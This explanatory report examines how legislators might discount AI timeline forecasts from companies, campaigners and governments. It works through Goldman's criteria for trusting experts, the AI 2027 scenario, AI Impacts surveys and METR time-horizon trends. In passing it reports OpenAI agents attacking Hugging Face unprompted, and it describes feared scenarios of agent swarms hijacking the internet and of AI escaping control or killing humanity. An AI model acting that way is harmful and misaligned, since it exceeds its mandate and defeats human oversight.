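# How far to discount AI timeline claims from interested parties in regulatory debate

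## Who makes claims about AI timelines, and to whom

An AI timeline claim is a statement about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some capability, or how likely it is to do so by a certain date. Legislators and regulators hear such claims from AI companies, the firms that supply and finance them, campaigners, and other governments. Most of these speakers stand to gain or lose from the regulator's decision, but many also know the technology better than anyone else the regulator could ask. How far to discount their claims is a new case of an old problem in philosophy and law, in which a layperson must rely on experts but has reason to doubt some of them.

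### The statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI, where a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm that behaved as badly but was more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

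Other heads of AI companies backed him within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on the same Saturday that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The White House disagreed. On Monday 14 September Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation, and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He accepted that AI carries risks but, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* noted, did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. President Donald Trump went further the same day, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, in a post that NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* quoted.

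Suppose a member of Congress had read all this by Monday evening and had to vote on a bill that made sense only if dangerous systems were about a year away. Very little of what she had read would have helped her judge whether they were. Vance and Trump asked why the companies wanted rules, which is a fair question, but neither offered a reason to think 6 to 12 months was wrong. Altman endorsed a slower pace and outside evaluators but did not say when a swarm could seize the internet. Only Amodei gave a timeframe, and he was describing a worry about what could happen, without putting a probability on it.

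Her one solid piece of evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had reported even though the report reflected badly on the company. That was a reason to take the possibility of serious incidents within a year somewhat more seriously. The number of chief executives who agreed was a much weaker reason.

### The parties and what they ask for

In this report, an interested party is anyone who could gain or lose money, power or status, or whose cause could be helped or hurt, depending on what the regulator believes. The term includes campaigners and governments as well as companies, and implies nothing about whether they are honest.

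Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, asked in September for a managed slowdown. Amodei wants every such company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments to attempt the same with authoritarian states. He thinks parts of this need legal help from government, because competition law may forbid rivals to coordinate. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for one. In January, Semafor reported, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, and he called for controls on chip exports to China and for transparency rules. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cited past progress instead: within four years, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing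 most of the code at major AI companies. He argued that political institutions move far too slowly for that pace. In his September essay, he also wrote that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and a developer has as much to gain from that claim as from a warning.

Chip makers and investors mostly want companies to keep building AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September and promised that everybody would win "in the AI race in America", according to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump technology adviser, has blamed the alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suspected a coordinated campaign tied to the election season and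 the growing threat from open-source AI. Investors are divided, since some own shares in the developers that are asking for rules.

Firms that favour open models, which anyone may download and run, fear rules that only a few large companies could meet. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, expressed a mild version of this concern. He backed independent auditors and added that both open and closed models must be able to thrive and that a handful of entities must not control the technology.

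Safety campaigners ask for more than the developers offer. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September, called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. One of his colleagues then put the chance that AI will end humanity in the near future at more than 10 percent, without giving a date. An open letter signed by Musk and others had already called for a pause in 2023, before these systems existed. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risk.

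Critics who focus on present harms want regulators to do the same. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that exist today, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

Governments are interested parties too. Trump wants data centres, no new guardrails and a lead over China, and he scolded Google for planning a $15 billion AI investment in Finland. Vance wants rules that Congress and the White House agree on, so long as the United States stays ahead. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned on 13 September that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and he named American models. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action on "unprecedented risks",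 according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*.

People who want no new rules rarely give dates. Trump told Huang's audience that the robots "will not be taking over", and called data centres the oil of the next 20 or 25 years, which is a forecast about wealth and implies little about capability. Huang and Sacks gave no dates in their reported remarks. But a flat denial is still a timeline claim, because it gives every future year a chance near zero. That makes it a bolder forecast than Amodei's. A legislator who votes against a bill because she thinks there is plenty of time is also relying on a date, even if nobody has given her one.

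These denials are not claims that AI is progressing slowly. Trump's case for data centres depends on AI becoming very valuable fairly soon, and his talk of a race with China would be odd if the payoff from AI were decades away. He may well agree with Amodei about how fast AI is progressing but disagree about the danger. A claim of slow progress would be, for instance, that AI will not be able to do most office work before 2045. Such a claim can serve an interested party, such as a firm that hopes to delay regulation, just as well as a claim of fast progress can, and it needs the same scrutiny.

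The same words often reach several audiences at once. Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations and social media shortly before the American midterm elections, while both their companies were preparing to go public. Trump spoke to voters through his posts and to a hall of investors over Huang's phone. Legislators therefore often hear statements that the speaker shaped at least partly for someone else.

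### Medians, AGI and discounts

Forecasters often give a median forecast, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2035 may still see a one-in-ten chance that it happens by 2028, and that chance may matter more to a regulator than the median. In his two claims with dates in 2027 and 2028, Amodei wrote that things "could" happen by then. Those dates are not medians, since a person can sincerely say "could" whether he thinks the chance is 5 percent or 60 percent.

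Many timeline claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. The predicted dates vary with the definition. A forecaster who means AI as capable as an average office worker will name an earlier year than one who means AI as capable as the best specialists. In January, Amodei described AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", which is a stricter standard than many definitions of AGI.

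Discounting a claim means letting it change one's belief less because of who is speaking. Suppose the legislator puts the chance of a destructive swarm within a year at 10 percent, and would raise that to 30 percent on the word of a well-informed expert with no stake in the matter. If she halves the increase because the speaker runs an AI company, she ends at 20 percent. Even a total discount would leave her at 10 percent, not zero. Much of the September commentary wrongly treated a bad motive for making a claim as evidence that the claim was false. Likewise, if she completely discounts Trump's denial, it gives her no reason to lower her estimate.

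### Deceit, sincere bias and selection

A discount can correct three different errors, and they call for different remedies.

A speaker is deceitful if he does not believe what he says. Vance made this accusation with his Trojan horse metaphor, as did Trump when he remarked that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The natural test for deceit is whether the speaker also acts as though his claim were true when doing so is against his own interests.

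Sincere bias means that the speaker believes the claim, but his interests or habits of mind have distorted the belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly. Her reputation with them depends on strong testimony, so her opinion may drift their way without her lying. Expertise offers little protection. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. His argument is about experts in general and does not settle how biased AI forecasters are, but it does mean we can't assume that people who know the field are immune. Sincere bias can't be detected by looking for signs of lying, only by examining how the speaker reached the forecast and how earlier ones turned out.

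Selection bias is harder to see, because it can mislead a committee even when every witness is honest and careful. People who expect AI to change everything soon have more reason to join an AI company, or to campaign against one, than people who expect little from it, and the latter may never testify. Cross-examination will not reveal this error because it lies in the sample of witnesses, but a committee can correct for it by seeking out people who did not volunteer.

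In practice, deliberate bias, unconscious bias and selection effects are difficult to tell apart from the outside. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some authors may have shaded their findings, deliberately or without noticing, or the companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising. A reader deciding how much to trust the next company-sponsored study can use the two figures without knowing which of these happened, but anyone trying to improve the studies would need to know.

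### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, when the novice cannot judge the subject itself. He listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
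- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

A novice can start with the arguments, but she can check only part of them. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can check whether it is true and esoteric if she can't. That OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is exoteric by now. Whether AI's contribution to building its successors will keep speeding up progress is esoteric, even for many engineers. The novice can still see whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. Goldman counts this as some sign of greater expertise, but he warns that a practised debater can fake it. By that measure, the September exchange gave her almost no evidence of who had more expertise, since Amodei offered reasons for his date and his opponents replied about his motives.

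Agreement among experts persuades people easily, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it should not. Let H be the claim, X the first expert and Y the second. X's belief counts in favour of H to the extent that X is more likely to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. When Y agrees, the novice multiplies X's ratio by a further one:

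P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If a second person would agree with someone's claim 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true, their agreement adds no evidence. If they would agree 80 percent of the time when the claim is true but only 40 percent of the time when it is false, their agreement doubles the odds that it is true. The value of the agreement therefore depends on whether the second person could have caught the first person's mistake. Altman has his own staff and models, and could in principle have caught an error of Amodei's. But a rival who shares Amodei's interest in the outcome might have agreed in either case. Altman's public agreement was also about pace, so it hardly bears on the date.

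Goldman argues that credentials raise the same difficulty, because they reflect the agreement of those who awarded them. He also warns that a whole field may share a bias. If researchers who compete for money habitually overstate their results to outsiders, a novice who consults more of them only encounters the same bias again.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Knowing them helps most when only one of two experts has an interest in the outcome. In the AI debate both sides usually have one, so the novice has to compare how strong those interests are and which way they might bias each side.

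Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is an astronomer who predicts a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130. Only a specialist can assess that prediction now, but anyone will be able to check it on the day. Anyone can also check a timeline claim when its date arrives, if the speaker worded it clearly enough. Amodei's 6-to-12-month timeline, for example, ends between March and September 2027. But a regulator may have to decide before then, and would have to rely on the speaker's past predictions.

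Someone who uses Goldman's list as a plan of work must first restate the claim in a form that could turn out false, because Goldman assumes that the two experts contradict each other about a single proposition, and Amodei and Trump do not clearly do so. Next, she can examine the arguments by finding out how the speaker made the forecast. She should consider interests before agreement, although Goldman lists them the other way round, because she needs to know what the speakers have in common before she can tell how much their agreement is worth. Then she can compare the claim with the views of other forecasters, including some with less at stake, and check how the speaker's earlier predictions fared. If the speaker has little or no record, she can use the record of similar claims in other industries. She should then return to the evidence, as some of what looked esoteric at the start will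 have become checkable. She can estimate the discount only after these steps. How to vote is a separate question, since a legislator may have good reason to act on a warning that she thinks will probably prove wrong.

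## Restating a warning as a claim that can be checked

Speeches and essays rarely contain a sentence that anyone could check, so the legislator from September has to write one herself and, if she can, ask the speaker whether it is what he meant. She needs answers to six questions:

- What will AI be able to do, or what will it have done?
- What observation would show this, and who would judge it?
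- By what date?
- How likely does the speaker think it is?
- What does the speaker assume will hold until then?
- Does the speaker mean that it could happen or that it will?

She might restate Amodei's worry about a swarm of agents as follows: "By 12 September 2027, AI agents acting without instructions will have hijacked computers across most of the internet and done at least $100 billion of damage." Amodei presumably gives this some real chance and Trump almost none. Writing the claim out also shows that the warning is ambiguous, because Amodei may have meant only that a swarm will be able to do this within a year, whether or not one does. Evaluators could test that ability on a closed network, but they would have to wait to see whether a swarm actually does it.

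### Thresholds, conditions and hedges

Words like "catastrophe" need a threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One very bad hurricane can cost that much, and Amodei's swarm would meet the threshold even without any deaths. Someone who saw only the headline of IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* would probably picture something worse, although the article gave the definition. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned the separate ratings into a single 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI, but the chance that at least one of the 18 risks comes about is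 probably higher.

The date also depends on whether the speaker means that a machine can do something, that firms use it, or that it has changed society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traced much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to forecasters using different ones of these three meanings. The review also found that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions. Restating a warning can therefore remove some disputes, but others will remain.

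Forecasters often attach conditions. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI models did text-based tasks. If recent trends persist, they wrote, models will complete most such tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030, at "minimally sufficient" quality. That is an unusually clear claim, with a capability, a measure and a date. It does not include the probability that the trends persist, and a listener who wants to know what will happen has to supply one:

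P(event) = P(event if the condition holds) × P(condition holds) + P(event if it fails) × P(condition fails)

Suppose she thinks the result is 90 percent likely if the trends persist and 30 percent likely if they don't, and gives the trends a 60 percent chance of persisting. Her overall figure is then 66 percent, so anyone who quotes her 90 percent without the "if" overstates her view by 24 percentage points.

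The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A lobbyist could cite either 8 percent or 18 percent from the same paragraph, depending on which figure supported his position.

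Verbal hedges are harder to turn into checkable claims. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader may take this to mean a 2 percent chance within five years, and another a 30 percent chance within one. NDTV reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, sees a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill all humans "potentially" within a decade. Taken literally, that is a 10 percent chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, and the chance that it does so would be lower. Hinton more likely meant a 10 percent chance that it happens, but a committee should ask him which he meant.

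### One developer and one sceptic

In January 2025 Amodei told The Wall Street Journal he was "relatively confident" that over the next two or three years models would appear in the workplace and "gradually get better than us at almost everything". Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* reported the remark alongside similar ones from his rivals.

His latest date is January 2028, but "gradually" makes it unclear whether he meant that models would be better by then or only that they would be getting there. "Almost everything" may or may not include manual work such as plumbing. "Us" could mean ordinary workers or the best in each field. He named no test that would settle the claim. "Relatively confident" suggests odds well above even, perhaps 65 to 85 percent, and "going to see" is closer to "will" than to "could". He stated no conditions but surely assumed some. If AI companies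 now follow his later request, made in September 2026, to slow down, his forecast could fail for that reason.

A full version might read: "By 31 January 2028, at least one AI system on the market will do better work than a typical professional in nine out of ten computer-based occupations, according to judges who don't know which work is whose. I think this is about 75 percent likely if nobody deliberately slows development." Half of that is invented, but it is still useful because Amodei could correct it, and the committee would learn more from his corrections than it did from the interview. If he declined, she could write a strict version and a lenient one and check whether her vote would differ between them.

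The other developers Axios quoted left out different details. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans and said it was "probably a handful of years away". Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but that claim has no date. According to a New York Times report that Axios cited, he also told Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's new term. That prediction is much easier to check, because the term ends in January 2029.

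Axios added a sceptical claim, that the industry keeps promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". This does worse on the six questions than Amodei's remark. Axios did not define the breakthroughs or say when they would come, if ever. Most of the promises were also not yet due. One made in late 2022 about "the next few years" had barely had time to fail by early 2025. Axios did list failures that anyone could check at the time, such as miscounting the repeated letters in a long word, but said nobody knew whether more computing power and better algorithms would fix them. A sceptic who wanted to be held to account would have written something like "No AI system will have all the cognitive abilities of humans before January 2029, and I am 90 percent sure of it."

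Axios was right that "a few years" is a convenient date for developers, because it is close enough to excite people and far enough off for them to forget. "Always a few years off" is just as convenient for sceptics, because they can repeat it every year and be wrong only once.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Worst-case framing presents the most harmful or fastest plausible scenario without its probability, or as if it were the expected one. Such a scenario may still be well worth describing. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts to prepare, as defence planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely the event is. The framing misleads when a listener mistakes a scenario, which describes one way things might go, for a forecast, which gives probabilities for what will happen.

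A story with names, dates and motives feels more real than a bare estimate, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent events and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In the story, AI systems take over coding in 2027 and then speed up AI research until, within about a year, they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

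When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 rather than 2027, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A footnote in the scenario stated that the team's median was somewhat later than the story and that the story showed "something like our mode", the single most likely year. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began, and they kept that year because it was still his mode and because, Alexander admitted, it would be annoying to change. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of things moving that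 quickly.

The mode and median of a forecast can be far apart. A forecaster might give AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spread the remaining 50 percent thinly over later years. His most likely year is 2027, but his median is the end of 2029, and he thinks there is a 77 percent chance that AGI will arrive after 2027. He could put 2027 on the cover of a report in good faith, but most readers would misunderstand him.

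Many people misunderstood AI 2027. In January 2026 a Guardian story, also published as Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had implied the authors were confident of 2027, or had compared the old mode with a new median. That comparison gives a delay of three years, from 2027 to about 2030, but his medians had moved by about two years. The project conceded that it had not displayed the medians very prominently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the name had drawn more attention to timelines than the team anticipated. He said they wrote two endings partly because a single ending might make them look more certain than they were. How people read AI 2027 mattered for policy because Vance was among its readers,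 as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

Lifland gave a reasonable defence of the method itself. He said he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and knowingly included guesses that would probably prove wrong. He put the chance of an AI adopting the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also explained that a story would be too calm if the writer chose the most likely event at each step. If something drastic has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, it is unlikely in any given month, but the chance of two years passing without a drastic event is only 48 percent.

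A committee that receives a scenario can ask its authors for their median estimate, the probability they give to events moving at least this fast, and the point in the story where their confidence drops. The AI Futures Project has answered the last question for AI 2027. It starts its role-playing exercises in the story's April 2027 because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The same questions will be worth asking about a November 2026 update from the project, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) and titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

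### Tasks, occupations and the AI Impacts survey

The answers to even a careful question can depend on its wording. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. To measure the effect of wording, it gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

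One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and concerned feasibility, not adoption.

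Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The 10 percent dates were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The order of the two dates is as strange as the size of the gap. An occupation seems to be either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The date for occupations should therefore come no later than the date for tasks, but it came 69 years later. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it also came more than 60 years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations in the newest round, which AI Impacts ran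 in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers still do not know why the date for occupations is later.

They have suggested several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or collapses. But this would explain most of the gap only if they expected enough disruption to delay AI by decades. The order of the questions seems a likelier cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured a robot surgeon, they may well have chosen a later date. Respondents may also have counted physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", or taken a task to be something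 narrow and well specified.

Or the respondents may have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption. Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake when they described the survey, writing that full automation requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of their text and people checked it, so a model may have made the mistake. In the journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues dropped physical work and adoption as possible explanations but kept the difference in instructions and the order of the questions. An experiment could separate these causes, for instance by putting the questions about surgeons and truck drivers before the question about tasks.

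The date 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. AI Impacts asked about half the respondents for the probability of an event by fixed future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. These respondents typically gave no estimates beyond 2073, so the later part of their curves is extrapolated. Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement.

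The other half received fixed probabilities and supplied the years. For all tasks, their answers reached 50 percent after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the people given fixed years. The published date of 2047 therefore combines one answer of about 2040 with another of about 2057, and nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. A committee can apply this with two questions, asking a witness for the year in which AGI becomes as likely as not and, later in the session, for the probability of AGI by 2035. If the answers are inconsistent, the witness probably has no settled forecast, and the committee should not treat either number as precise.

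Journalists can change the wording further. The survey's question about very bad outcomes covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described headlines that were all about a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The answers also varied with the researchers' own wording, with between 38 and 51 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

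A campaigner can tell a committee that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people by 2047, while a trade association tells it 2116, and both will have quoted the survey correctly. A legislator should ask which question produced each number. She shouldn't settle on a date halfway between them, because an unexplained gap of 69 years is a reason to give both dates less weight.

### Moving definitions of AGI

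The survey's organisers at least wrote their definitions down before anyone answered. In public debate, people often decide what AGI means after seeing what the machines can do. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the company's new model Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg column on Insider.gr. If Astra counts as AGI, Altman has kept his reported promise to Trump more than two years early, but he has yet to keep it if AGI requires every cognitive ability that humans have, as Hassabis said. A developer without a system that meets Hassabis's definition in January 2029 will be tempted to use the looser one.

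Amodei's 2025 statement could also be reinterpreted later. If the models of January 2028 write most software but can't run a small business, he could say that "almost everything" always meant tasks rather than whole jobs, and nobody could prove otherwise.

Critics can make the opposite move. A critic might have argued in 2025 that AI was far from human level because it miscounted letters. Once a model counts them reliably, the critic can say that counting never mattered and name a new failure. Critics can nearly always find one, because every system has weaknesses and "general" has no agreed boundary. They may reasonably raise their standard when they learn that a test was easier than it looked, but they should then admit that they expected machines to fail the old test, and count that wrong prediction against themselves.

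Forecasters can change their definitions without meaning to avoid being checked. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2020 forecast about a "point of no return" and a 2023 forecast about automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Part of the apparent change in his views between those dates may come from the change in definition. Lifland separates his milestones more carefully. In the AXRP interview he put his medians at about 2032 for AI that automates coding, 2035 for AI that beats top experts at basically all cognitive tasks, and 2036 for superintelligence, which requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice as wide as the gap between the best human and the median one.

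Often the simplest remedy is to drop the term "general intelligence". Sarma and colleagues proposed events that would oblige a government to reconsider its assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. The second would need an agreed way of measuring research, but neither depends on the meaning of that term. The AI Futures Project offers to bet with people who dispute its forecasts, which requires both sides to agree in advance on what counts as winning. Betting with witnesses would be inappropriate for a legislator, but she can ask each of them, before the hearing ends, to write down what result by what date would show they were wrong.

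## How timeline forecasts are made and revised

Once a witness has made a claim that could turn out false, the legislator can ask how he arrived at the date. Forecasters extend trends, build quantitative models, survey experts, pool guesses on forecasting platforms or judge from results that only insiders have seen, and many mix these methods. All five leave room for preference, because the forecaster always has to make some choices that the data don't settle. A forecaster who hopes for an early or late date can often reach it through choices that each look reasonable, and may not notice that he is doing so.

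### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them METR paid experienced professionals to do the task against the clock, and averaged the successful times. Each AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

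P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the formula gives a success rate of one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a system works alone, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The horizon also does not cover everything a professional does in two hours. The human testers came to each task without prior context, as a new hire would, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks. Even within the test suite, GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about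 that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a trend to a date

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged suite. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, had the longest 50 percent horizon in the table, at 320 minutes. METR also calculated how long the horizons of leading systems had taken to double, and the result depended heavily on the starting year.

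Suppose the legislator wants to know when AI will complete a one-month task half the time. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the horizon has to grow 31-fold from Opus 4.5's, which takes just under five doublings:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(10,020 / 320) = doubling time × 4.97

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month tasks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
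| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The first and last dates are almost 18 months apart. A campaigner for urgent rules could quote February 2027 and a firm that wants delay could quote July 2028, and both would be using METR's figures correctly.

There is a case for each start year. The series from 2019 is the longest, but its first three points come from METR's older suite. The trend since 2024 reflects how companies build AI now, but it has few points. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January table, attributed the recent speed partly to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A forecaster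 who expects that should not extend the 89-day trend for long. *How to game the METR plot* raised another problem, that in 2025 the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading systems' horizons lay.

The choice of success rate affects a forecast as much as the choice of start year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 70 minutes, a tenfold difference, or about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, AI will reach 80 percent reliability on one-month tasks later than 50 percent reliability, by about 10 months on the fastest trend and 22 months on the slowest.

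Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a leading system of mid-2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. The trends that start in 2023 and 2024 both cross this easier range, which probably explains some of their speed.

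### METR's correction and the 16-hour limit

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The curve-fitting software had included a penalty on steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat, which raised the 50 percent horizon for the strongest systems. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. If Opus 4.5's 320 minutes fell by the full 20 percent and the doubling times stayed the same, the dates in the table would move only one to two months later.

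Other choices matter more than the correction. The post explaining it, METR (2026), also gives results from alternative methods, most of which lowered the recent 50 percent horizons. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, although METR found no sign that the system had memorised them. Allowing for errors in the human completion times might reduce it by 25 to 40 percent. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest uncertainty.

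The growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of the human times changed doubling times by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every system alike cancels out of the growth rate. A witness who says "horizons have been doubling every few months" is therefore making a better-supported claim than one who says "AI can now do 12-hour tasks". In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of the original study's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

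In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5. The one-month task in the table is ten times longer than the longest horizon METR considers reliable, so none of the three dates should be treated as a measurement.

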